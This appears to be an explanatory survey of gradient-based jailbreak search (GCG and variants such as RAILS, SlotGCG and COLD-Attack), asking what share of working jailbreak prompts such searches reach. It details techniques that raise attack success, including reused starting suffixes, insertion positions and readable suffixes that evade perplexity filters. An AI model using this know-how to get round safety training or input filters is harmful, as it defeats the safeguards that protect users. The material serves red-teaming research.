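# How much of the space of jailbreak prompts gradient-based search can reach

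## What a jailbreak prompt is and what coverage means

A large language model is a program that continues text. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. A chatbot picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The user's message is only part of the input, because the chat software places it inside a template that marks whose turn it is and often includes standing instructions from the developer.

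A jailbreak prompt is an input that makes a model give output that its developers trained it not to give. Developers do this safety training because a model trained only on internet text will answer many requests that they want it to refuse. In a common version, they collect pairs of answers to the same request, mark the acceptable one, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers it uses to compute its output) to make acceptable answers more probable. The resulting model refuses most harmful requests, but other answers remain possible, and their probabilities depend on every token of the input.

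People wrote the early jailbreak prompts by hand, typically as invented scenarios or role-play. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automated method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, a string of usually unreadable tokens. It swaps one suffix token at a time, using gradients (derivatives that estimate how a change in the input would change the output) to pick promising swaps. A swap improves the suffix if it raises the probability that the model's answer opens with a fixed phrase of agreement, called the target response.

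An attack like this can show that jailbreak prompts exist, but not how many others there are or whether the same search could find them. A developer who tests a model with GCG needs to know both, since an attack may fail because the model is robust or only because the search missed the prompts that work.

### The word "purple" as a harmless example

Real harmful requests make poor teaching examples, and people disagree about which answers to them count as harmful. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, avoided both problems by defining an output as unsafe if and only if it contains the string "purple" or "Purple". They used ChatGPT to generate 3,552 questions that invite the word, on 17 topics, and fine-tuned three chat models to prefer answers without it. One fine-tuned model, when asked what colour red and blue make,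 described a colour intermediate between the two. On held-out test questions, the models trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers avoided the word every time, compared with 11 to 15% of the time before fine-tuning.

Kim and colleagues then ran GCG on ten of the training questions, with "Purple" at the start of the answer as the target response. With the resulting suffixes attached to the test questions, the fine-tuned models avoided the word in at most 3.5% of their answers. The search did take more computation after fine-tuning. On one model, a 20-token suffix and 100 steps had been enough before, but GCG now needed at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps. Fine-tuning had stopped ordinary prompts from producing the word, but GCG could still find unusual prompts that did.

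### Who can run such a search

GCG needs the model's weights to compute gradients. The jailbreak literature calls an attack with this access white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send prompts and read the responses, as with most commercial chatbots. The US standards agency NIST (2025) reserves "white-box" for attackers who also know the training data, and uses "gray-box" for those who know the weights but not the training data. By that definition, most GCG experiments on downloadable models are gray-box.

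An attacker without access to a model's weights can still use gradient search by optimising a suffix on an open model (the source model) and trying it on the closed one (the target model). A suffix transfers if it also works on the target model.

### Judges and the attack success rate

With the purple model, a program can check for success by looking for a string. Other requests need a judge, usually automated, to decide whether the answer is harmful. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, counted an answer as harmful only if a list of keywords and a trained classifier both flagged it. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) uses a classifier that grades answers from 0 to 1. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, compared six judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 prompts and responses. He used the language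 model Llama-3-70B as the judge for a benchmark of attacks.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested requests for which the judge rates the model's answer harmful. It is the standard figure in this field, but it can mislead. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the true criterion for success, which researchers generally cannot consult, from the judge used in its place, which is often a poor substitute. They also warn that precision alone is not enough, since a rule that calls any answer containing the word "hibiscus" unsafe would be perfectly exact but have nothing to do with safety. The same limit applies to "purple", which is a good example for studying how a search works but a poor one for studying harm.

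The number of attempts affects the ASR as much as the judge does. If a prompt succeeds 5% of the time, a researcher who tries it once per request will report an ASR of about 5%, while one who tries it fifty times and counts a request as a success if any attempt works will report about 92%. Both figures are correct but measure different things, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues object to comparing rates from studies that count successes differently.

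### The feasible region and the part a search can find

*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the feasible region of a model A, written F_A, as the set of prompts that jailbreak A, out of the set V^n of all n-token prompts from a vocabulary V. F_A contains everything a search on A could find, but a search explores only part of it. That part is the search region, F_A^s, and its extent depends on the attack's objective. If a second model B has feasible region F_B, the prompts that jailbreak both models form the shared region, F_A ∩ F_B. A search on A alone gives good transfer to B when much of F_A^s lies inside the shared region. Yang and colleagues argue that a rigid target response pushes F_A^s out of the shared region, and they tested this by relaxing the target.

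F_A depends on the request, the chat template and the judge as well as on the model. When the chatbot picks tokens with some randomness, a prompt has a probability of success instead of a fixed outcome, so defining F_A also requires a threshold for how often a prompt must work. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated these probabilities for 100 prompts and found that they spread over many more values as the randomness increases, even though the average success rate hardly changes until the highest settings.

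*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) makes a similar decision explicit for suffixes that should work on many requests. It defines J(s) as the probability that suffix s jailbreaks the model on a randomly drawn request, and the high-risk set as all suffixes with J(s) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. At τ = 0.5, a suffix must work on at least half of all requests. Raising τ can only shrink the set. A suffix in the feasible region for one request may fall outside the high-risk set because it fails on too many others.

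Yang and colleagues define F_A^s as a subset of F_A, so every prompt in it works by definition. Actual objectives are less reliable, and Liao and Sun found suffixes that scored well but failed to jailbreak the model. A search also doesn't visit every prompt that its objective would score well. The framework therefore needs to distinguish the search region (the prompts that the objective scores as good) from the reached set (the prompts that one or more runs actually produce).

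An attack on the purple model that aims for "Purple" as the first word gives a poor score to a prompt that makes the model answer "The mixture is purple". That prompt is still a jailbreak, so it is in the feasible region but outside the search region, and the attacker has to change the objective to find it. Another prompt might make the model open with "Purple", which puts it in the search region, but it is outside the reached set if a particular run never finds it. A longer run or a different starting point might find it.

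### A small worked case

Suppose that for some request, models A and B each have exactly ten jailbreak prompts, and five prompts work on both. An attack on A uses an objective that scores six of A's ten prompts as good. Runs of the attack find four of those six, and one of the four also works on B.

| Quantity | How to compute it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible region of A | all prompts that jailbreak A | 10 |
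| Search region (successful part) | prompts in F_A that the objective scores as good | 6 |
| Reached set | prompts that the runs produce | 4 |
| Shared region | F_A ∩ F_B | 5 |
| Coverage | reached prompts in F_A ÷ all prompts in F_A | 4/10 |
| Share that transfers | reached prompts in F_A ∩ F_B ÷ reached prompts | 1/4 |

Coverage is the share of the feasible region that a search method can reach. Here the search reaches four of the ten prompts, so its coverage is 40%. It misses four of the others because of the objective and two because of the search procedure. The ASR for this request is still 100%, because finding any one of the ten counts as a success. If every request in a benchmark were like this one, the attack would have an ASR of 100% while missing most of the prompts that work. If a developer then blocked the four known prompts and further runs of the attack kept returning them,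 its ASR would fall to zero, but a different search could still find the other six.

Coverage does not determine transfer either. Half of A's prompts work on B, so four prompts drawn at random from the ten would include two shared ones on average. The search found only one, so it found more prompts specific to A than a random draw typically would. A different search might find just one prompt, which also works on B. Its coverage would be 1/10, but its transfer rate would be 100%.

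### How large the space is

Real models have far more than ten candidates. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take 32,000^20 forms, or about 10^90. At 100 tokens, the length that GCG needed against one of the purple models, there are about 10^450 possible suffixes.

A search tests very few of these. Liao and Sun ran GCG for 500 steps on most models, testing 256 candidate suffixes per step, or 128,000 in total. Zou and colleagues tested 512 per step, or 256,000 in total. The number of distinct suffixes is slightly lower, because GCG sometimes tests the same suffix twice. *Faster-GCG* (2024) reports that 5.9% of evaluations were repeats in a smaller setting of 100 steps with 64 candidates per step.

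A run of 128,000 candidates therefore examines roughly one suffix in 10^85. Coverage, however, is the fraction of the feasible region F_A that a method reaches. A run could cover most of F_A if only a few thousand suffixes worked and the gradients led the search to them, but F_A is probably larger than that. If just one suffix in 10^60 worked, F_A would still contain 10^30 suffixes, and a single run could reach at most about one in 10^25 of them. Any method's coverage would then be close to zero when counted by individual suffixes. Coarser comparisons are more useful, such as which kinds of successful prompt each method can find.

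### Why nobody has measured the feasible region

The size of F_A equals the number of possible suffixes multiplied by the probability that a random one works. That probability is too small to estimate by testing random suffixes. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) explains that if an event is much rarer than one in n, n random inputs will almost always produce zero instances of it, and we can't tell from that whether its probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

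They looked for better estimators using models of one, two or four layers, small enough that the true frequencies could be checked. The rare event was a particular token being the most probable next one. They measured the true frequencies with about four billion random inputs for each model and type of input, selected tokens with frequencies between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and then allowed each estimator only 65,536 runs of the model. The most accurate methods searched for inputs that produce the token and corrected for the bias that the search introduces. One of these methods searched using steps adapted from GCG.

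Measuring coverage is circular because an estimator that has to find successful inputs will tend to overlook the ones its search cannot find, and those are the prompts it needs to count. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that searches over input tokens often return an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest targets. They propose working with the model's internal activations instead, which reduces the problem, but they also tested only models of one to four layers on single tokens. Estimating F_A for a full harmful answer from a commercial chatbot is much harder, and no one has produced a credible estimate.

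### What researchers count instead

Researchers use several partial measures in place of coverage, the simplest of which is the number of distinct successful suffixes. Rajput and Subramanyam point out that an optimisation attack normally returns one suffix for each request although many others succeed, so its output describes little of the space. Liao and Sun kept the other candidates and reported the number of distinct successes separately from ASR; on one model it ran into the thousands per request. This count is a lower bound on the size of F_A, but coverage also needs a denominator, which the count does not provide, and the suffixes counted may be near-copies of each other.

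Diversity measures are meant to account for the near-copies. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, sorted prompts into a grid of 625 cells by how indirectly they phrase a request and how much authority they claim. With 15,000 queries each on Llama-3-8B, GCG filled 7.2% of the cells and MAP-Elites, an algorithm designed to collect varied solutions, filled 63%. The gap is suggestive, but a cell counts as filled even if the answer was harmless. On GPT-5-Mini, MAP-Elites filled 72% of the grid without one harmful result. The axes also describe readable wording, which a suffix attack mostly leaves unchanged, so the grid's design nearly guarantees a low figure for GCG. At least one of the GCG figures must also be wrong, because the paper lists 173 harmful cells for GCG, but 7.2% of the grid is only 45 cells.

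Munshi and colleagues call their percentage "behavioral coverage", but "coverage" has other meanings in safety testing. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), a coverage score is the number of threat categories, out of six, in which a test finds at least one failure. A method could score six out of six and still reach a negligible part of F_A.

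*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that used GCG to generate 100 different suffixes for each request by changing only the random seed, for a total of 10,000 on each of four models. If new seeds keep producing new successes, a single run has left much of the search region unexplored. But all the runs share an objective, so they provide little evidence about jailbreak prompts that the objective scores badly.

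Evidence about those prompts has to come from other methods. When a handwritten prompt or a different algorithm succeeds on a request where GCG failed, F_A was not empty and GCG missed part of it. Yang and colleagues, for example, observe that some handwritten jailbreaks transfer well, although gradient search seldom finds anything like them. Comparing methods can prove that a gap exists but can't show its full size, because the other methods are incomplete too, and the counts leave out any prompt that every known method misses.

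## How gradient search chooses the next prompt

GCG begins with a placeholder suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and replaces one token at each of several hundred steps. The prompts that a run can find therefore depend on how GCG picks each replacement, which it does by estimation, random sampling and direct testing.

*Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) traces GCG to two older methods. HotFlip, a 2018 attack on text classifiers, used gradients to pick the single replacement that looked best. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for finding prompts automatically, took a shortlist of the best-ranked tokens instead, because the top-ranked token is often not the best one. GCG kept the shortlist but applied it to every position in the suffix at once.

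### One step of GCG

The loss measures how far the model is from giving the target response. For a prompt x, it is

L(x) = −log p(target response | x)

The probability of the whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the target is the single token "Purple" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2%, the loss is about 6.2. At 50% it would be about 0.7. (Researchers have criticised the use of a fixed target, but that concerns what the search aims for, not how it moves.)

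A 20-token suffix with a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 640,000 single-token swaps. Testing a swap requires running the model, so GCG can't test them all. It uses the gradient to narrow them down.

Gradients describe the effect of small changes, and a token cannot change by a small amount. But the model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the rest of its computation varies smoothly with those numbers. The conversion is equivalent to multiplying a table of embeddings by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The derivative of the loss with respect to the entry for token v estimates how the loss would change if the position held slightly more of v. No text corresponds to such a mixture, but one backward pass through the model gives this derivative for every token at every position.

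Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, a later variant of GCG, show that ranking tokens by this derivative is the same as ranking them by a straight-line estimate of the loss after the swap:

L(e_v) ≈ L(e_i) + ∇L · (e_v − e_i)

Here e_i is the embedding of the current token, e_v is the embedding of its replacement, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to e_i. The estimate is very accurate for tiny steps, but the embeddings of two tokens can lie far apart, and the loss may curve between them.

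For each position, GCG uses the gradient to list the k tokens with the lowest estimated loss. Zou and colleagues set k to 256, so twenty positions gave 5,120 swaps, or 0.8% of all possible swaps. GCG then draws 512 swaps at random from the lists and runs the model on each resulting suffix to compute its exact loss. It keeps the suffix with the lowest exact loss for the next step.

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a filter that implementations of GCG add. GCG drops a candidate if converting its tokens to text and back gives different tokens, unless every candidate fails this test. For example, the tokens "pur" and "ple" might come back as the single token "purple", so a user who typed the text could never produce the original pair. GCG can therefore normally return fewer suffixes than the 32,000^20 possible token sequences.

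### A step on the purple model

Suppose the request asks what colour red and blue make, the suffix is "table river nine", and the current loss is 6.2. In this small example, GCG lists two replacement tokens per position and tests four of the six possible swaps. All the losses are invented.

| Swap | Estimated loss | Exact loss | Probability of "Purple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "table" → "cloud" | 4.2 | 6.5 | 0.15% |
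| "river" → "violet" | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| "nine" → "paint" | 5.3 | 4.6 | 1.0% |
| "nine" → "spoon" | 5.8 | 6.0 | 0.25% |

The swap with the best estimate, "cloud", makes the suffix worse. GCG keeps "table river paint", which raises the probability of "Purple" from 0.2% to 1%. It drops "violet", which also helped, and never tests "violet" and "paint" together. It may propose "violet" again at the next step, but the rest of the suffix will have changed, so "violet" may no longer help.

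A better swap may also have existed outside the lists. Replacing "nine" with "grape" might have cut the loss to 3.9, but GCG could not have tested that swap if its estimate was too poor to make the lists.

### What single swaps miss

Twenty swaps are enough to turn any 20-token suffix into any other, and a run has 500 steps, so distance alone doesn't put any suffix out of reach. But to reach a given suffix, every intermediate suffix has to beat the other candidates at its own step.

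GCG changes one token at a time, so it has trouble finding prompts that need two tokens to change together. Suppose the loss is 4.6, one swap alone would raise it to 5.0, another alone would raise it to 5.2, and both together would lower it to 1.5. GCG would have to accept one of the rises first. The gradient doesn't reveal that the pair would help, because the straight-line estimate for two swaps is the sum of their separate estimates and leaves out their interaction. Testing every pair of swaps is impractical, since a 20-token suffix has nearly 200 billion.

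GCG tends to miss a prompt if every route to it passes through a rise in loss. The algorithm that Zou and colleagues published can raise the loss, because it adopts the best of its 512 candidates even if all of them are worse than the current suffix. But in that case it picks the candidate that raises the loss least, and it may undo the swap at the next step, so it is unlikely to get through a region of higher loss that takes many swaps to cross.

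A search that accepts only improvements can't get past a prompt that no single swap improves. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) describes how HotFlip gets stuck because it picks one position at random and tests only the best-ranked tokens there. Once it has failed to find an improvement at every position, it repeats the same tests. The paper's alternative moves down the ranking when the top tokens fail, which avoids the repetition, but it still accepts a swap only if that swap is an improvement.

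A suffix that no single swap can improve is called a local minimum. The local minimum a run reaches depends on where the run starts and on its random draws. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) measured both effects in feature visualisation, which uses the same kind of search to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. They ran GCG on 50 mostly difficult features of Gemma 2 2B, three times from a prompt of random tokens and three times from a prompt written by a language model.

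The model-written start did better in 62% of comparisons, but random draws also made a large difference. Even from the same start, the best and worst runs typically differed by 20% of the highest activation in a reference dataset, so a single failed run is weak evidence that no good prompt exists.

### How accurate the gradient's ranking is

Su and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of tokens with the tokens' real effects in attacks on dense retrievers, which are models that match search queries to passages. The gradient picked the best swap only 9% of the time and one of the ten best 58% of the time. The figures may differ for chatbots, but an error rate like this explains why GCG tests hundreds of swaps instead of testing only the top-ranked one.

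To examine the ranking more closely, Cardoso and colleagues took prompts from earlier GCG runs on 50 features and generated 64 swaps for each from lists of 1,024 tokens. The swaps that helped came almost evenly from all parts of the lists, though the largest gains clustered at the top. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens helped more often. The gradient was thus useful for excluding poor tokens and finding an occasional big improvement, but it was a poor guide to whether a listed token would help at all.

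The experiment also included 64 swaps drawn from the model's own predictions of which token fits the context. Many of the swaps that helped were ranked very low by the gradient, and the lowest-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. GCG would rarely include such tokens in its candidate list. If the same bias exists in jailbreaking, it would steer runs away from a whole type of suffix, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The gradient could be more or less reliable for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak can succeed in many ways, while a feature may respond to one specific word.

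Xu and colleagues point to a flaw in the ranking formula, which can rank a distant token above a better-aligned one. The formula estimates the gain from a swap by multiplying the length of the gradient, the distance between the two embeddings, and the cosine of the angle between the swap's direction and the direction in which the loss falls fastest. With a gradient of length 1, a token at distance 3 and an angle of 60 degrees scores 1.5, while a perfectly aligned token at distance 1.2 scores 1.2. The formula's straight-line estimate is also likely to be less accurate for the distant token.

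To fix this, TAO-Attack shortlists tokens by direction alone and only then favours those with a larger estimated gain. It succeeded on every tested request on three models, while GCG succeeded on 98% with Vicuna-7B, 54% with Llama-2-7B and 92% with Mistral-7B. TAO-Attack also uses a different loss, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the new ranking. Xu and colleagues report that in separate tests the new ranking raised success rates and reduced the number of iterations. But the comparison with GCG also includes I-GCG, a variant that keeps the old ranking and uses more varied targets, changes several tokens at once and starts from suffixes found on easier requests. I-GCG also reached 100% on all three models, so although the flaw in the old ranking is real, an attack can evidently succeed without fixing it.

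### Whether a better gradient would help

Searches that use the same gradient can have very different success rates depending on how they spread their tests across positions in the prompt. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, which tests all its candidates at one position per step. Both methods made 512 tests per step from lists of 256 tokens. When the task was to make the model output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded on 88% of strings on Vicuna-7B and AutoPrompt on 25%. On Llama-2-7B the figures were 57% and 3%.

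Replacing the exact gradient with a rough prediction barely changed GCG's success rate in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026). A linear formula computed the prediction from the model's internal activations, and the rest of GCG stayed the same. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the success rate for Qwen2.5-3B was 50.9% with the predicted gradient and 49.4% with the exact one. It was 19.4% against 17.2% for Llama-2-7B, and 4.4% against 5.0% for Qwen3-4B. All of these differences are within the margin of error.

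Smoothing the gradient didn't help much for single requests. In *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, Zhang and Wei (2024) averaged the gradient over successive steps. In runs of 20 steps on Vicuna-7B, the best setting raised the success rate from 75.0% to 76.6%. When they optimised one suffix for many requests, the rate rose from 38.1% to 48.6%. A larger gain is plausible in this case because the gradient changes from one request to the next. However, the gain is uncertain because results varied widely between the five repetitions, with a standard deviation of 15 points with averaging and 9 without.

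These results suggest that GCG tolerates a poor gradient because the exact tests catch most of the gradient's errors, but they don't show whether GCG needs a gradient at all. Ciosek and colleagues included a control without a gradient, but it attached random tokens without searching. It succeeded on 5.9% of HarmBench requests on Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% on Llama-2-7B, which shows only that some kind of search helps. Testing whether the gradient is needed would take a search that proposes random swaps and, like GCG, tests them exactly.

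### Searching without gradients

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes an early attack of roughly this kind. Its random search changes a few adjacent tokens at a random position in a 25-token suffix and keeps the change only if it makes a chosen word, such as "Sure", more probable as the start of the answer. The search runs for up to 10,000 iterations and needs only the model's output probabilities.

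"Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks" wrapped each request in a handwritten template with rules for how the model should answer. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, the template alone succeeded on none of 50 requests. Adding a random search for a suffix raised the success rate to 50%, and starting that search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. An earlier evaluation found a 54% success rate for GCG on the same model, but GCG ran without the template, so the comparison isn't a fair test of gradients. The random search could also change several adjacent tokens at once, which GCG can't do in one step.

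*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) compares GCG with RAILS, a method that searches without using gradients. RAILS starts from random text without a template, swaps tokens at random, and moves to the candidate with the lowest loss. GCG and the basic version of RAILS had the same suffix length of 20 tokens and the same budget of 250,000 evaluations. On Llama-2-7B, RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests (plus or minus 4 points) and GCG on 45% (plus or minus 5).

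The gradient therefore added little or nothing on this model and budget. This is compatible with the finding that better-ranked tokens help more often, because a batch of hundreds of random swaps will usually contain an improvement anyway. The gradient might matter more with fewer tests per step.

The full version of RAILS reached 80%, mostly because of how it chooses its final prompts. It records every suffix it tests. After the search, it picks 100 of them, half for their low loss and half from different points in the run, and uses a classifier to check which ones produce harmful answers. Even a single prompt chosen this way succeeded on 78% of requests. The suffixes with the lowest losses were often near-copies from the same local minimum. The search had already tested suffixes that worked, but passed over them because others had a slightly lower loss.

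### Wider reach or a cheaper route

Two methods with equal attack success rates may still find different prompts, because the rate counts requests, not suffixes. Basic RAILS and GCG both swap one token at a time and aim for a fixed target response, so either will get stuck on a suffix that no single swap improves. But RAILS's random search can propose any swap, while GCG excludes more than 99% of them at every step. In principle, RAILS can therefore reach somewhat more suffixes, which might include the punctuation-heavy ones that the gradient undervalues.

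Random search and gradient search may differ in practice. Nurlanov and colleagues applied a filter that blocks text a language model finds improbable, set strictly enough to reject 5% of real user prompts. With the filter in place, RAILS succeeded on 38% of requests on Llama-2 and GCG on 14%. Random search may find more natural text, or the gap may come from the extra selection in the full version of RAILS.

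RAILS extends reach more clearly when it attacks several models at once. GCG can't easily combine gradients from models with different vocabularies, because the gradients don't line up. RAILS only needs to compute the loss on each model, so it can search for one string that works on all of them. For a single model and a fixed target, however, the evidence mostly suggests that RAILS finds prompts similar to GCG's with less access to the model and less memory. It needed the same budget of tests as GCG to get the same result.

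### How much the starting string decides

The jump from 50% to 100% in the random-search experiment came from a better starting suffix. LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025) studied this effect with GCG in *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*. They first optimised suffixes on 25 HarmBench requests, then attacked 50 others, starting each attack from the stored suffix with the lowest initial loss on that request. They allowed only 16 candidates per step instead of 512, which makes the starting point matter more. The results for Llama-2-7B were as follows.

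| Starting suffix | ASR | Median steps to success |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 22% | 340 |
| Exclamation marks | 50% | 185 |
| One suffix optimised on all 25 requests | 58% | 197 |
| Random choice from 25 stored suffixes | 78% | 122 |
| Best of 5 stored suffixes | 98% | 3 |
| Best of 25 stored suffixes | 100% | 2 |

The judge was lenient and counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Even so, changing only the starting string raised the same algorithm's success rate from 22% to 100%. On Vicuna-7B, a less robust model, the success rate was at least 96% with every starting string.

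A higher ASR can come with lower coverage. The median run took two steps, so in at least half of the runs the final suffix differed from a stored one in at most two of its twenty tokens. The attack succeeded on all 50 requests largely by reusing 25 old suffixes. LeVi and colleagues acknowledge that starting from stored suffixes may make the attacks less diverse, and warn that training a model against these attacks could leave it exposed to other jailbreaks.

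LeVi and colleagues explain the reuse of suffixes as starting points by looking at the model's internal activations. They average the activations on requests with a suffix, subtract the average without it, and treat the difference as the direction in which the attack pushes the model. They compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. On Llama-2, the directions at steps 100 and 500 of GCG had a similarity of 0.91. For the suffixes reused as starting points, the similarity was at least 0.98 between any two of the stages compared. As the optimisation went on, the attacks also moved further from the refusal direction, which others have used to explain transfer. LeVi and colleagues conclude that GCG gradually pushes requests along a single "compliance direction".

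If that is right, different runs find related prompts. Two suffixes might have no tokens in common but the same effect inside the model, and a hundred runs with new random seeds could add many suffixes to the reached set without adding a new kind of jailbreak. However, the measurement does not fully support this conclusion, because it compares averages over many requests at different stages of optimisation, not one run with another. Individual runs could point in different directions and still have a stable average. LeVi and colleagues also cite earlier research that found several compliance directions across different jailbreak methods, so a search that keeps to one of them could miss prompts that work through the others.

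## Limits on prompt length, position and wording

The attacker excludes most prompts before a GCG run begins. The usual set-up leaves the request unchanged, adds 20 tokens after it, and allows any vocabulary token in each of the 20 positions. With this set-up, the search cannot reach a jailbreak prompt that has 40 extra tokens, or extra tokens before the request, however long it runs.

### Length

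There are about 10^270 possible 60-token suffixes, compared with 10^90 possible 20-token suffixes. If adding a little filler text rarely stops a suffix from working, the 60-token suffixes should include versions of most short jailbreaks, as well as many jailbreaks that don't fit into 20 tokens. GCG needed a much longer suffix for one of the purple models after fine-tuning, which is consistent with this.

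However, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that a longer suffix can make an attack less effective. They tested several suffix lengths on Gemma-7B, running 1,000 iterations of random search for each, and measured the attack success rate and the average log-probability of "Sure" as the first word. Both were best at 25 tokens and worse for shorter and longer suffixes. They call this trend U-shaped, though the curve is an inverted U if higher values are better.

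They give two reasons for the decline. The first is that long suffixes are harder to optimise. More tokens should allow a higher probability of "Sure", but on average the search ended with a lower one, which they attribute to a complex loss landscape. The small budget of 1,000 iterations may also have contributed. Each iteration changes a few adjacent tokens, so each token in a 60-token suffix is changed less than half as often as each token in a 25-token suffix.

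The other reason is that with very long suffixes, such as 60 tokens, the model often answered an unrelated request, and an answer to any request can begin with "Sure". The 60-token run had the lowest ASR, although its probability of "Sure" was not the lowest.

Li, Wang and Mao (2025), in *LARGO*, found the opposite trend with an attack that writes readable suffixes. On Llama-2-7B, its ASR rose from 13% with 50 tokens to 19.5% with 100, 42% with 200 and 65% with 300. The best length therefore depends on the search method and probably on the model, so 25 tokens is not a general optimum.

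*Mask-GCG* (2025) estimates how much each token in a finished GCG suffix matters, deletes the least important ones, and restores them if the loss rises. Across three models, this removed on average 4.1% of the tokens from 20-token suffixes (about one token) and 7.5% from 30-token suffixes (about two). Nearly all the tokens in these suffixes therefore contributed to the low loss. The method only trims suffixes that GCG has already found, so a different, shorter suffix might still exist.

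### Position

An attacker can insert text before, between or after the tokens of a request, so a 15-token request has 16 slots. Twenty extra tokens can be divided among these slots in about 3.2 billion ways, and GCG uses only the one that puts all twenty at the end.

Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SlotGCG*, tested whether the end of the prompt is the best place for adversarial tokens. For each of 50 harmful requests, they inserted five tokens into one slot at a time, ran GCG for 100 steps on Llama-2-7B, and compared the final losses. The end slot never had the lowest loss. But with 16 slots, it would have the lowest loss for only about three of the 50 requests even if position made no difference. The experiment therefore shows that other slots can do better but gives little indication of how poor the end is.

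The SlotGCG attack picks slots by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much a model's computation at one token draws on another token. It puts a probe token into every slot and measures how much attention the probes receive from the template tokens just before the answer, using the upper half of the model's layers. It then puts more adversarial tokens in the slots whose probes received more attention and optimises them with ordinary GCG. The attack success rate rose from 52% to 80% on Llama-2-7B, from 58% to 78% on Llama-2-13B and from 56% to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. It rose by only six points (three requests) on Vicuna-7B and did not change on Mistral-7B or Qwen-2.5.

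In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) compared only two positions for the adversarial tokens, before the request and after it. They ran GCG once for each position on 100 requests per model. They then moved each finished string to the other position and counted a success if either placement worked.

| Model | Optimised in front | Same string, either end | Optimised at the end | Same string, either end |
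|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Neither position works better in every case. On Qwen2.5, GCG found a working prefix for at least 15 requests for which it found no working suffix. The "either end" columns count two attempts per string, so some increase is expected.

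Eddoubi and colleagues also found that in successful attacks with a prefix, attention in most layers was still higher on the request than on the adversarial tokens, and attention to the prefix was especially low in the later layers. SlotGCG scores slots by attention in the later layers, so it may undervalue slots near the front. However, the two papers measure attention from different tokens, so their results may not conflict.

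### Wording

GCG suffixes are usually unreadable, which makes them easy to detect by their perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}))

n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01, their product is 0.0001 and the perplexity is 10, the same as if every token had a probability of one in ten. A perplexity filter rejects prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold. Jeong and colleagues used the small model GPT-2 with a threshold of 1,000, and the filter blocked every attack they tried, including SlotGCG.

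Requiring low perplexity excludes nearly all token strings. The probabilities of all possible 20-token suffixes to a request add up to 1, and a suffix with a perplexity of 50 or less has a probability of at least 50^-20. At most 50^20 (about 10^34) of the 10^90 possible suffixes can therefore meet that limit. That is still far more than any search could test, but the bound doesn't measure how many of them are jailbreaks.

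*COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) built readability into the objective. The attack minimises a weighted sum of a term for the target response, a term for fluency, and a term that keeps refusal phrases out of the suffix. It uses gradient steps with added random noise to adjust a score for every vocabulary token at every position, and a language model then helps turn the scores into text. The table gives the ASR on 50 requests, as judged by GPT-4, and the average perplexity, measured with Vicuna-7B.

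| Method | Llama-2 | Vicuna | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 68%, PPL 5,740 | 92%, PPL 822 | 42%, PPL 814 |
| GCG with a perplexity penalty | 28%, PPL 1,142 | 70%, PPL 78 | 32%, PPL 123 |
| COLD-Attack | 66%, PPL 25 | 86%, PPL 33 | 90%, PPL 26 |

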